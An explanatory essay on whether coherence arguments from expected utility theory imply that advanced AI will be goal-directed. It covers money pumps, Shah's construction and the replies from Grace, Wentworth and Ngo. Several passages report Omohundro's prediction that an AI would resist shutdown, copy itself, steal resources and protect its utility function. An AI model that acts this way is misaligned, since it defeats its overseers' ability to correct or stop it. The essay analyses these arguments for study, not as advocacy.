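# Do coherence arguments constrain behaviour, or behaviour together with preferences and beliefs? The inference from coherence to goal-directedness

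## What is a coherence argument, and what has it been used to show?

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences or beliefs break certain rules will end up worse off by its own preferences. The rules are the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy. An agent that obeys them is called coherent. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. For most of their history, these arguments were about how people ought to choose.

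In the 2000s some writers on artificial intelligence began to use coherence arguments for prediction. They reasoned that if incoherence leaves an agent worse off, a capable enough AI system will not stay incoherent, so we can know something about its behaviour before it is built. Some went further and concluded that any advanced AI will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that every possible behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, so that coherence alone predicts nothing. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that coherence constrains behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has. Shah and Grace disagree about what the coherence axioms apply to.

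### Preferences, credences and expected utility

An agent prefers one outcome to another if it would rather have the first. Preferences alone only rank outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

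Take someone who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and has credence 0.3 in rain.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

Someone who maximises expected utility carries the umbrella. If their credence in rain drops to 0.2 and their utilities stay the same, carrying it has an expected utility of 7.8 and leaving it has an expected utility of 8, so they go out without it. A neighbour who sees this can't tell from this alone whether the person has a low credence in rain, or has a high credence but hardly minds getting wet.

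### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit this pattern. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of an apple and a 70% chance of a pear. It has four axioms, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains roughly as follows.

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries. Either it prefers one of them or it is exactly indifferent.
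- **Transitivity.** Preferences do not run in a circle. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in probability do not produce abrupt reversals. If an agent prefers five dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to a broken leg, then some chance of a broken leg is small enough that the agent would accept it for a shot at the five dollars.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

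If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the possible outcomes and L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. Add 100 to every utility in the umbrella table, or double them all, and the decision stays the same.

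A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. It proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising the expectation of some utility function. The agent need not calculate or store this function. The outcomes can be anything, and Levine allows them to be entire trajectories, meaning everything that happens from the first moment to the last. The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms, and it doesn't apply to an agent with circular preferences.

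Coherence arguments are meant to give a reason to accept the axioms. They are separate from the theorem, so one can accept the mathematics and still doubt every such argument.

### Losing something for nothing

The usual first example is an agent with circular preferences. In the version from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the agent prefers apple to pear, pear to quince, and quince to apple. Suppose that it starts with an apple and will pay one cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers.

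1. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince.
2. It pays a cent to swap the quince for a pear.
3. It pays a cent to swap the pear for an apple.

The agent has its apple back and three cents fewer, and it is ready to go round again. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it began but poorer. The agent has also followed a dominated strategy, one to which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Here the alternative was to keep the apple and the money. (The example does need the agent to care about the three cents. AI Impacts secures this by having the agent want all of the fruit, and by having the fruit for sale, so that lost money means lost fruit.)

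An agent that foresees the whole series of swaps can avoid this trap. It knows that once it holds the pear it will pay to return to the apple, so the second swap would leave it with the apple and three cents poorer. It would rather have the quince, so it stops after one swap, having paid one cent for a fruit it prefers to the one it started with. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this point and sets a stricter test, in which the agent must know its decision problem in advance and still end up paying for something it could have kept for free. He argues that more elaborate pumps pass this test for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only "almost a money-pump argument".

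Independence is the axiom people are best known for breaking. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, shows how this can leave people worse off. Most people would take a certain million dollars over a 90% chance of five million. Most would also take a 45% chance of five million over a 50% chance of one million. Yet the second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it, where heads pays nothing and tails leads to the original choice. No utility function fits both answers. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first answer requires one million to have more than 0.9 times the utility of five million, and the second requires it to have less.

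To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky adds a switch, initially set to the safer option. Before the coin toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the riskier option, since it prefers a 45% chance of five million. If the coin comes up tails, the agent faces a choice between a 90% chance and a certainty. It prefers the certainty, so it pays a second penny to move the switch back. It has then spent two cents, and the switch is in its original position. If the coin comes up heads, the agent has spent one cent and receives nothing.

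Credences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. It values a bet that pays a dollar if it rains at 60 cents, and values a bet that pays a dollar if it stays dry at the same amount, so it would buy each for 59 cents. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent spends $1.18, collects a dollar and loses 18 cents whatever the weather. If the credences add up to less than 1, the agent loses money by selling the bets instead. With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, it would sell each bet for 41 cents, collect 82 cents in all and then owe a dollar.

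Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and Gustafsson traces the argument to work by Frank Ramsey published in 1931. Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that hardly anyone buys and sells bets at a single price, or values a dollar gained exactly as much as a dollar lost. He treats the betting story as shorthand for an argument with weaker assumptions, in which the agent only has to prefer more apples to fewer. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails, and is offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple now. It values the offer at 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it gives up one apple and gets back 0.8 however the coin lands.

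Worked cases like these are not a general proof. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls them intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and he cites harder results, such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, as actual proofs. Under that theorem, any rule for acting on observations either is equivalent to starting with some credences and updating them by the laws of probability, or does strictly worse than a rule that is. Yudkowsky is persuaded because many separate results lead to the same structure. The 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that an agent must obey every axiom to avoid such losses.

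### From avoiding losses to seeking resources

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument about AI before Yudkowsky's essay. Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources.

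Omohundro says that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything it values in return. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. Markets and natural selection both reduce such irrationality, but only where a competitor is already exploiting it. A system that can rewrite itself, by contrast, can look for every weakness it might ever have and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. The limit of that process is a rational economic agent. Such an agent will protect its utility function, because a future version with other aims would work against its present ones. It will also want space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal.

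Omohundro (2007), in the talk *Self-Improving AI: Designing 2030*, deals with completeness in a couple of sentences. He calls it reasonable to require that all outcomes be comparable, because a system may have to choose between any two of them. But while a forced choice guarantees that the agent will take one of the two outcomes, it does not obviously follow that the agent preferred the one it took, unless preferring something just means taking it.

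Yudkowsky's version relies less on self-modification than on what human observers could notice. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful machine may act inconsistently somewhere. But if people cannot see the inconsistency, the machine will look to them as if it had consistent preferences. He concludes that probabilities and utility functions are the best default guess at how a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would appear to us.

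Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits these two writers with inspiring a "surprisingly simple argument" that advanced AI will behave as if maximising expected utility. Grace's post for AI Impacts reconstructs a longer chain that ends in danger to people. With Omohundro's point about resources added, the chain looks like this:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will, in at least some situations, do worse by its own preferences than it could have done.
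2. Advanced AI systems will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by their own preferences, because their makers, the competition they face and their own efforts at improvement all push that way.
3. So advanced AI systems will, roughly, maximise expected utility.
4. To maximise expected utility is to pursue goals.
5. More resources help with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will seek resources and guard the ones they have.

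A great deal depends on step 4, and so on what it means to pursue a goal. In this dispute, goal-directedness means consistently acting so as to make certain outcomes more likely across varied situations. Levine shows why the variety matters with the example of a thermostat whose output someone has rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. When the room cools, the thermostat calls for heat, which turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. With its normal wiring, the thermostat seemed to pursue a warm room, but it produced one only as long as nothing around it changed. A strongly goal-directed system would find another way to warm the room. Shah relied on an intuitive sense of goal-directedness instead of defining it, and Grace takes his usage to include behaving similarly across situations and accumulating resources.

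The four axioms seem to require much less than that definition does. They require a consistent ranking of lotteries over outcomes, but an outcome can be anything from a warm room to one exact sequence of twitches. Shah's construction relies on this freedom, so step 4 needs a separate argument.

Omohundro assumes that intelligent systems have goals and does not really argue for it. At the start of his talk, he defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The abstract of the 2008 paper likewise starts from "goal-seeking systems". He uses coherence to predict that a system with goals will combine them into a single consistent utility function and then defend that function.

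### What did Yudkowsky claim?

Readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky meant to assert step 4. Shah thought that the Arbital essay and a talk by Yudkowsky on AI alignment seemed to claim that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's imply goal-directed agents. A reviewer commenting under Shah's post agreed that this inference fails but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made it. The reviewer took him to be claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, then it must be an expected utility maximiser, and so expected utility is the right mathematics for modelling it. Shah replied that it hardly mattered which claim Yudkowsky intended, since readers came away with the stronger one, as Shah had himself.

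The Arbital essay mostly supports the reviewer. Yudkowsky says repeatedly that coherence does not determine which things to value, or how much, and he never derives a desire for resources from it. Every agent in his examples already wants something definite, such as more fruit, more money or more lives saved. But his closing remarks are about sufficiently advanced machine intelligence in general, and he does not show that such a machine would want anything similarly definite. A reader could understandably take the conclusion to cover more than the examples do.

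In one of those examples, Robert runs a hospital and has $100 million to spend. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. If Robert cares only about the number of lives he saves, he has wasted lives, because he could have saved more with the same money. If he never does this, an observer can describe him as trading dollars for lives at a consistent price (with some complications over options too big for the budget). Yudkowsky adds that this price describes Robert's behaviour and need not exist anywhere in his head.

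The charge of waste, though, depended on assuming that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, as well as on his behaviour. If he thinks a child's life is worth that of several adults, as Yudkowsky allows he might, the same purchases may waste nothing. Similarly, the fruit trader lost three cents for nothing only if it attached no value to holding a quince and then a pear along the way, and an observer can't tell from the trades alone whether it did. These cases raise the question of whether the axioms constrain only the choices an observer can see, or those choices together with the preferences and credences behind them.

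## Can any behaviour be described as maximising expected utility?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility if the utility function can depend on everything that happens. Rohin Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a recipe for constructing a utility function from any behaviour so that the behaviour maximises it. The recipe is correct apart from one detail. People disagree about how much the recipe matters, because it works only if an agent can have preferences about anything.

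### Shah's construction

The recipe starts from the agent's policy, a rule that gives its action in every situation it could meet, including those it never does meet. For Shah a situation is a history, which is everything that has happened up to that moment, including the agent's own acts. Take any policy and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects this utility each time it acts, and the amounts add up.

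Suppose the agent acts n times. No single action can earn more than 1, so no total can exceed n. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 every time and n altogether, however the world responds. Its expected utility is therefore n whatever its credences are, and no other policy can do better. (Shah says that any other policy gets less. Strictly, a policy that differs only in situations that never arise gets the same, but nothing depends on this.)

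Consider a robot that twitches twice, left or right each time. Its policy is to twitch left first, then do the opposite of whatever it did the first time.

| Twitches | Utility of first twitch | Utility of second twitch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot twitches left and then right, which earns the highest total. It has three histories to respond to (nothing yet, a left twitch, a right twitch) and two responses to each, which makes eight possible policies. For each policy, there is a table like this one in which that policy earns the highest total. Someone who learns only that the robot maximises some utility function therefore can't rule out any of them.

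The robot still maximises expected utility when we add chance. Suppose a light comes on between the two twitches with probability 0.3, and the robot's policy is to twitch right if the light is on and left if it is off. The robot gets a utility of 2 either way, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2, and it would be 2 with any other probability. A lower credence in rain changed the decision in the umbrella example, but changing the robot's credences would not change what it does, because its utility function already contains the whole policy.

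The detail that needs repair concerns actions that bring everything to an end. A commenter under the post, who had co-written an earlier paper containing the same construction, pointed out the problem. Put the robot on a table with up to ten twitches ahead of it, and suppose that a left twitch at the start sends it over the edge and destroys it. If its policy is to twitch left first, following the policy earns a total of 1. Twitching right first gives up that 1 but leaves nine more twitches, each of which could earn 1. So the policy does not maximise U after all. The solution is to set utility to zero for ever after the first departure from the policy. Any rival then does exactly as well as the policy until it departs and earns nothing afterwards, so it can't come out ahead. Shah accepted the correction and explained that he had been imagining an agent that never stops acting. (In that case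 later actions must count for less than earlier ones, or the totals are infinite and there is no comparing them.)

Another commenter wondered whether a constantly twitching robot might still be dangerous, since it might seek resources to protect itself from breaking down and no longer being able to twitch. Shah replied that a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator will not do this. If the robot breaks down, it was maximising a utility function that favoured its breaking at exactly that moment. This is because an observer writes the utility function after seeing the whole policy, and the robot never uses it.

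### Agents with a utility function and no goals

Shah gives three examples of agents that maximise expected utility in this sense without seeming to pursue any goal. One is the twitching robot. Another always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A". The third follows a list that someone has made by picking an action at random for every possible history. (The picking happens once, in advance. If the agent tossed a fresh coin each time, there would be no single action that it takes after a given history, and one would have to count the toss as part of the history or describe the agent as indifferent.)

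The "A" agent behaves very regularly. If its options are "accept" and "decline", it accepts, and if they are "abstain" and "buy", it abstains. But renaming the options may reverse its choice, even though each option still leads to the same result. An agent that was trying to bring about some result across varied situations would not choose differently just because the labels had changed.

A dishonest trader could take all of this agent's money by calling the offer "accept". But a money pump counts against an agent only if it leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences, and this one has shown no sign of caring about money. Shah finds it hard to see the twitching robot or the random agent as having preferences at all, so he doubts it makes much sense to talk of exploiting them.

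Shah answers the objection that these agents are stupid, whereas the argument about AI concerns intelligent ones. He says a machine could have a model of the world good enough to predict the results of each action and still not use it when choosing. Someone who refuses to call that machine intelligent has made goals part of the definition of intelligence. Shah fully agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about what people build, not a consequence of coherence.

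A physical objection also came up in the comments. A list with a separate random entry for every history would be too long for any real machine to store. If two things can happen at each step, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories after 300 steps, or about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine must therefore follow a much shorter rule, and perhaps short rules that produce capable behaviour tend to involve goals. Shah agreed with the broader point but noted that random twitching needs only a short rule. The objection rules out the third agent but not the other two.

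He makes an exception for an agent that explicitly stores a utility function and acts by maximising it. He expects such an agent to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits inside the agent must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions seem to him especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

### Histories and world states

The construction treats whole histories as outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem permits this, but it equally permits outcomes to be world states, meaning how things stand at one moment. Whether the fruit trader from the previous section did anything wrong depends on which we choose. It lost three cents for nothing if outcomes are world states, but if they are histories, it may have been paying to have a quince and a pear along the way.

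Shah uses this to explain how his construction is compatible with a theorem that seems to have content. Most of the axioms are about lotteries, so in a world without chance they require only that preferences over outcomes not run in a circle. If the outcomes are histories, an observer sees the agent choose one history over the rest, but never sees it choose among the others. Ranking the actual history above all the others is enough to satisfy this requirement.

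Utility functions over world states can fit fewer behaviours. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) prove this in *A simple toy coherence theorem* for an agent that moves between states in a world without chance, where only the final state has any value. They describe an agent that can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is, and no interesting utility function fits this policy.

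Suppose an agent can move between a red room and a blue room, but always ends in the one where it started. When it starts in the red room, it could have gone to the blue one, so red must be worth at least as much as blue. The reverse holds when it starts in the blue room, so the two rooms must have the same value. By the same reasoning, with more rooms, the only utility function that fits gives every final state an equal value. That function fits every policy, so it can't distinguish this agent's policy from any other.

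For the general theorem, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where S′ runs over the states that the agent can reach from S in one step. Suppose the agent, when it could move to either A or B, picks A from one starting point and B from another at the same time step. If both choices are optimal, A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states to which they lead. These equalities can link up, so that X equals Y and Y equals Z. Once the links connect every final state, only the uniform utility function is left. If they don't connect every state, some other function fits. An agent that is inconsistent between red and blue but never passes up a green room could be maximising a function that ranks green above the other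 two.

The theorem needs the restriction to final states because, if utility can also attach to earlier steps, any policy is optimal again. One can reward whatever the agent does at each step enough to outweigh everything that comes later, which is a slight variant of Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a nontrivial requirement when an agent acts now for the sake of distant results. An agent that is incoherent about distant results can still count as maximising utility, but that utility must come mostly from the near term, as with a robot whose utility depends only on its present twitch. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

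Even the restriction to final states can fail if the states contain enough detail. Suppose each room has a logbook that shows where the agent started, so there are four possible final states. If utility is 1 when the agent ends in the room where it started and 0 otherwise, staying put is the best policy from either room, and the utility function is not uniform. The function is still over world states, but those states include information about the agent's history. Real world states routinely include such information, in memories, records and wear.

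### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers had run into this difficulty well before the dispute about AI. In a 1996 paper on decision theory as an account of practical rationality, James Dreier considers someone who chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another and Z over X on a third. Her preferences seem circular. But the Y she turned down is not quite the Y she later took, since it came at a different time and alongside a different alternative. If she is free to care about such differences, no choices could reveal intransitive preferences. Philosophers call distinguishing options in this way fine individuation, and Dreier saw that it threatens to make the axioms trivial.

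Sometimes the finer description is clearly the right one. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest who can choose from three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one. When only the two smaller slices are there, she takes the smallest. She is being polite and never takes the largest slice on the plate. Her choices seem inconsistent if the options are the individual slices, because her preference between the two smaller ones reverses, but they are consistent if the options are "largest" and "second-largest".

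A similar move works for the choices about millions of dollars from the previous section, where most people's answers fit no utility function over amounts of money. Suppose that regret makes getting nothing worse if you turned down a certain million. Let five million have a utility of 1, one million 0.8, nothing 0, and nothing with regret −2. In the first choice, the certain million has a utility of 0.8, and the 90% chance of five million has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. In the second, the 45% chance of five million has an expected utility of 0.45, and the 50% chance of one million has an expected utility of 0.4. Both popular answers therefore maximise expected utility.

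Baccelli and Mongin criticise this way of dealing with the problem, using a closely related pair of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They object that the theorist adds regret only where it is needed, though an agent prone to regret should also feel some when it plays safe and the larger prize would have come up. They also object that the choices avoid violating the axiom only because it no longer applies to them once the outcomes have changed. They cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without limits on redescription the theory becomes empty, both as a description of choice and as a guide to it.

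Philosophers have proposed limits on when two outcomes count as different. John Broome's rule is that they must differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under another rule, which Baccelli and Mongin associate with Dreier, the agent must actually prefer one. Dreier points out that an observer can always make someone's choices look rational by crediting them with an odd extra preference, but if the person doesn't have that preference, the violation is real. He suggests asking the person which distinctions they make. Baccelli and Mongin think this would work for the cake but probably not for Allais's gambles, since people can feel regret without dividing up the outcomes as the theorist does.

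Both limits depend on something besides the agent's choices. Broome's requires a standard for what it is reasonable to care about, and Dreier's requires a fact about what the agent does care about. The construction for the twitching robot uses neither.

### What would incoherent behaviour look like?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tries to say what it would take for behaviour to be incoherent in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He begins by noting that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single time, over mostly hypothetical choices, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction is about how advanced AI systems will appear to us as we watch them act over time. Connecting the two requires a definition of coherence for behaviour observed over a period of time.

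Ngo considers two definitions of coherence. In the first, the outcomes are world states. Behaviour is coherent if, for some utility function that gives each state a fixed value, the agent always takes the action with the best prospects, counting both the next state and the best it can do from there. In the second, the outcomes are all the ways the universe could play out from beginning to end. All behaviour is coherent under that definition, for the reason Shah gives.

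Ngo applies both definitions to a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller is incoherent under the first definition, at least if staying put was an option, but may be coherent under the second, because they may simply like travelling in a circle. Yudkowsky uses trips like this one as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have meant the second definition.

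The first definition also has a problem, because it excludes goals that seem sensible. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any single moment can't settle whether they succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly also seem to care about how an outcome is reached, not just the outcome itself. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about world states, and Ngo thinks that humans mostly don't.

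The first definition is also nearly as permissive as the second. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are slightly older and remember the trip. Their choices therefore never form a cycle, just as in Dreier's example. We ignore such details when we judge people. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we consider them inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing. But the axioms allow an AI to treat a tiny difference of this kind as enormously important.

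Ngo concludes that the claim about advanced AI has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that people find important, and that the standard coherence arguments then no longer apply. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He may be conceding too much. Once someone has decided which differences matter, the axioms apply to the resulting outcomes as they do to any others, and Wentworth and Lorell's example of the two rooms shows that they can then rule out some behaviour. But Ngo seems right that the mathematics doesn't determine which differences matter.

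Ngo later added a note to the post saying that he stood by its general argument but was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful. He then rewrote the post to separate the choices an observer sees from those the agent would make if it faced every possible pair of lotteries. This distinction matters for the second definition, because an agent could prefer one whole history to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. These preferences would violate the axioms, but an observer who sees only one history would never detect the violation.

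### Resources and counterfactual behaviour

Wentworth had objected to Shah's argument some years before the toy theorem, in a review of Yudkowsky's Arbital essay. He called it wildly misleading to claim that all behaviour can be rationalised as expected utility maximisation. He thought that discussions of coherence concentrate too much on von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that theorems like Wald's, which Yudkowsky cites, are more relevant. As Wentworth reads them, these theorems assume that there are resources, such as money or energy, and concern systems that don't waste them. A system prefers X to Y if it will spend resources to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same state with fewer resources in every possible case, it has wasted some and is not an expected utility maximiser. One can still describe it as a maximiser by counting the waste as part of what it wanted, but only by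 adopting a trivial notion of resources and outcomes.

Wentworth's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has limited energy and swims in search of food. He expects coherence theorems to yield real predictions about how it swims. He counts it in their favour that these predictions might be false, since a description that fits any behaviour could never be wrong.

He also pointed out that we can often learn what a system would do in circumstances that don't actually occur. An agent that stays in the red room all day may simply like the red room. An observer can rule this out only by knowing that it would have stayed in the blue room as well. This knowledge helps once someone has fixed what the outcomes are, as in the two-room example, where the outcomes were the rooms alone, without the logbooks. It doesn't defeat Shah's construction by itself, because a policy already covers every possible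 history, including those that never happen.

Shah accepted most of this. He agreed that if an AI has resources that it values only for what they can get it, coherence does imply something about its behaviour. He added that the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system. He was objecting to a much more abstract argument, which infers that a system is dangerous from the fact that it is intelligent alone. Wentworth replied that they basically agreed, but he still thought that many readers had come away from Shah's post believing that coherence arguments are harder to apply than they are. Shah was worried about different readers, who had come away from Yudkowsky's work believing that a few mild axioms imply AI risk. Both misreadings probably happened. In a footnote to *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell say that Shah knew his slogan was misleading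 in isolation and used it because he had no better way to make a different point.

### What Shah did and did not claim

Shah distinguishes two reasons to expect AI systems to be goal-directed. Intelligence by itself might imply goals, or people might be especially likely to build systems with goals. His post argues only against the first. A reviewer said the post matters because it limits the types of valid argument for worrying about goal-directed AI, and Shah said this was exactly right. In the same discussion, he still wrote that people probably will build goal-directed agents. He later thought it more likely that powerful systems would be goal-directed, because he had come to take deep reinforcement learning more seriously as a way to build them. There may be good reasons to expect an AI to care about outcomes, such as training that grades it on results, but they are additional premises.

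Shah's objection is to step 4 of the argument set out earlier, the move from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. It also applies to the related worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Shah imagines a utility function that assigns every history either 1 or 0, then changes the value of a single history, in which he needlessly stubs his toe, from 0 to 1. The function is now slightly wrong, but the worst it can cause is a stubbed toe. A catastrophe would require the function to be wrong about something much broader, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah thinks the worry is better stated as one about slightly wrong goals, and no coherence argument shows that an agent must have goals.

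He suggests that this offers some hope, because we could try to build AI systems that maximise expected utility only in the empty sense and so avoid the usual dangers. The construction shows that such systems are logically possible, but it doesn't help us design one that is more useful than a robot that twitches.

Shah's critics mostly accept the construction. AI Impacts, where Grace published her reply, agrees that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rank that history above every other. Grace argues that we can still predict something from coherence, because an agent that already has particular preferences and beliefs can't replace them with whichever utility function fits what it did.

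## What does coherence constrain, if not behaviour alone?

Coherence constrains an agent's behaviour together with its preferences and beliefs. Suppose someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but usually nothing has gone wrong, because they wanted a few days in Paris. Grace uses this case to explain Shah's point that an observer can excuse almost any behaviour. Now suppose a second traveller takes the same flights but has no interest in a visit. They bought the first ticket because living in Paris seemed better than living at home, and the second because the reverse seemed true, though nothing had changed in between. This traveller has wasted both fares. The two travellers behaved the same way and differed only in what they wanted.

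Grace accepts Shah's construction but rejects the conclusion she thinks he draws from it, that we learn nothing about what a creature will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility. She says coherence arguments constrain "combinations of external behavior and internal features", where the internal features are preferences and beliefs. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour shows that some agent could behave this way coherently, but not that this agent does. Grace allows that Shah may have meant only that an agent could logically be coherent without seeming goal-directed, and she agrees with that.

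### Policies, preferences and credences

We can make Grace's claim more precise by describing an agent as a triple (π, P, C) of its policy, preferences and credences. Coherence is then the set of triples in which P obeys the axioms, C obeys the laws of probability, and π always picks an option with the highest expected utility given P and C.

Shah argues that for every policy π, some P and C make the triple permitted. Grace argues that fixing P and C to those of a particular agent usually rules out most policies. Both can be true. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 by itself allows any value of x, but if y is 3, x must be 7.

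Suppose the robot that twitches twice moves one step left with each left twitch and one step right with each right twitch, and wants only to finish where it began. Four of its eight policies bring it back. Only two of those four would also bring it back if its first twitch had gone the other way. With ten twitches, 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences bring it back. If it instead wants to get as far left as it can, the only sequence that works is ten left twitches.

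How much behaviour coherence rules out therefore depends on the agent's preferences. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can follow any policy and remain coherent, and Grace mentions that a twitching creature might be such an agent. Coherence also allows strange preferences. Grace agrees that a creature is not incoherent if it values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days.

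Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "coherent". In the weaker sense, an agent is coherent if some preferences and credences would fit its policy. This is true of every agent, and Shah's construction shows that it predicts nothing. In the stronger sense, an agent is coherent only if its own preferences and credences fit its policy. Not every agent meets this condition, so it does predict something, but only if we know a little about what the agent wants and believes.

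The results in the previous section where coherence did constrain behaviour to some extent all relied on limiting the preferences, P. Wentworth and Lorell required all value to lie in final states, and Wentworth's argument about bacteria assumed resources that a system values only for what it can get with them. Each assumption rules out preferences that would have made certain policies coherent. If an entity has no preferences at all, there is nothing to put in for P. AI Impacts accordingly restricts coherence arguments to creatures with preferences that their choices might thwart.

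P can't simply be a utility function, because then every agent's preferences would be consistent from the start. Grace raises this problem in a footnote and suggests several alternatives. P might be a collection of pairwise comparisons, which can be circular, or a noisy set of feelings about the agent's options combined with some prohibitions. She also considers a rule that maps situations to actions, but that would just be the agent's policy, which can't conflict with itself. Grace needs P to be something that helps produce the agent's actions but that those actions can fail to serve.

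Decision theorists use similar triples. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, defines a model of expected utility theory as preferences between acts, a credence function and a utility function that together satisfy the expected utility rule. His definition leaves open whether preferences are dispositions to choose or a kind of desire. Grace's claim concerns agents whose choices and desires may not match, so it needs the policy as a separate item.

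### What an umbrella reveals

A simplified version of the umbrella decision shows how behaviour, preferences and beliefs limit one another. Carrying the umbrella reduces a person's utility by 1, whatever the weather. Getting wet reduces it by c, and happens only if they leave the umbrella at home and it rains. If their credence in rain is p, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of p × c, so they should carry it when p × c is greater than 1.

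| Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | Carry it |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | Carry it |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | Leave it |

As before, a neighbour who sees the umbrella can't tell which of the first two rows describes the person. Someone with the credence and cost in the last row would be incoherent if they carried an umbrella, but they would look the same to the neighbour.

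If the neighbour assumes that the person is coherent, then on seeing the umbrella the neighbour can rule out every combination in which p × c is less than 1. A neighbour who also knows that getting wet costs this person 5 can infer a credence of at least 0.2. One who instead knows that the credence is 0.1 can infer that getting wet costs at least 10. A neighbour who knows both numbers in the last row can predict that a coherent person will come out without an umbrella.

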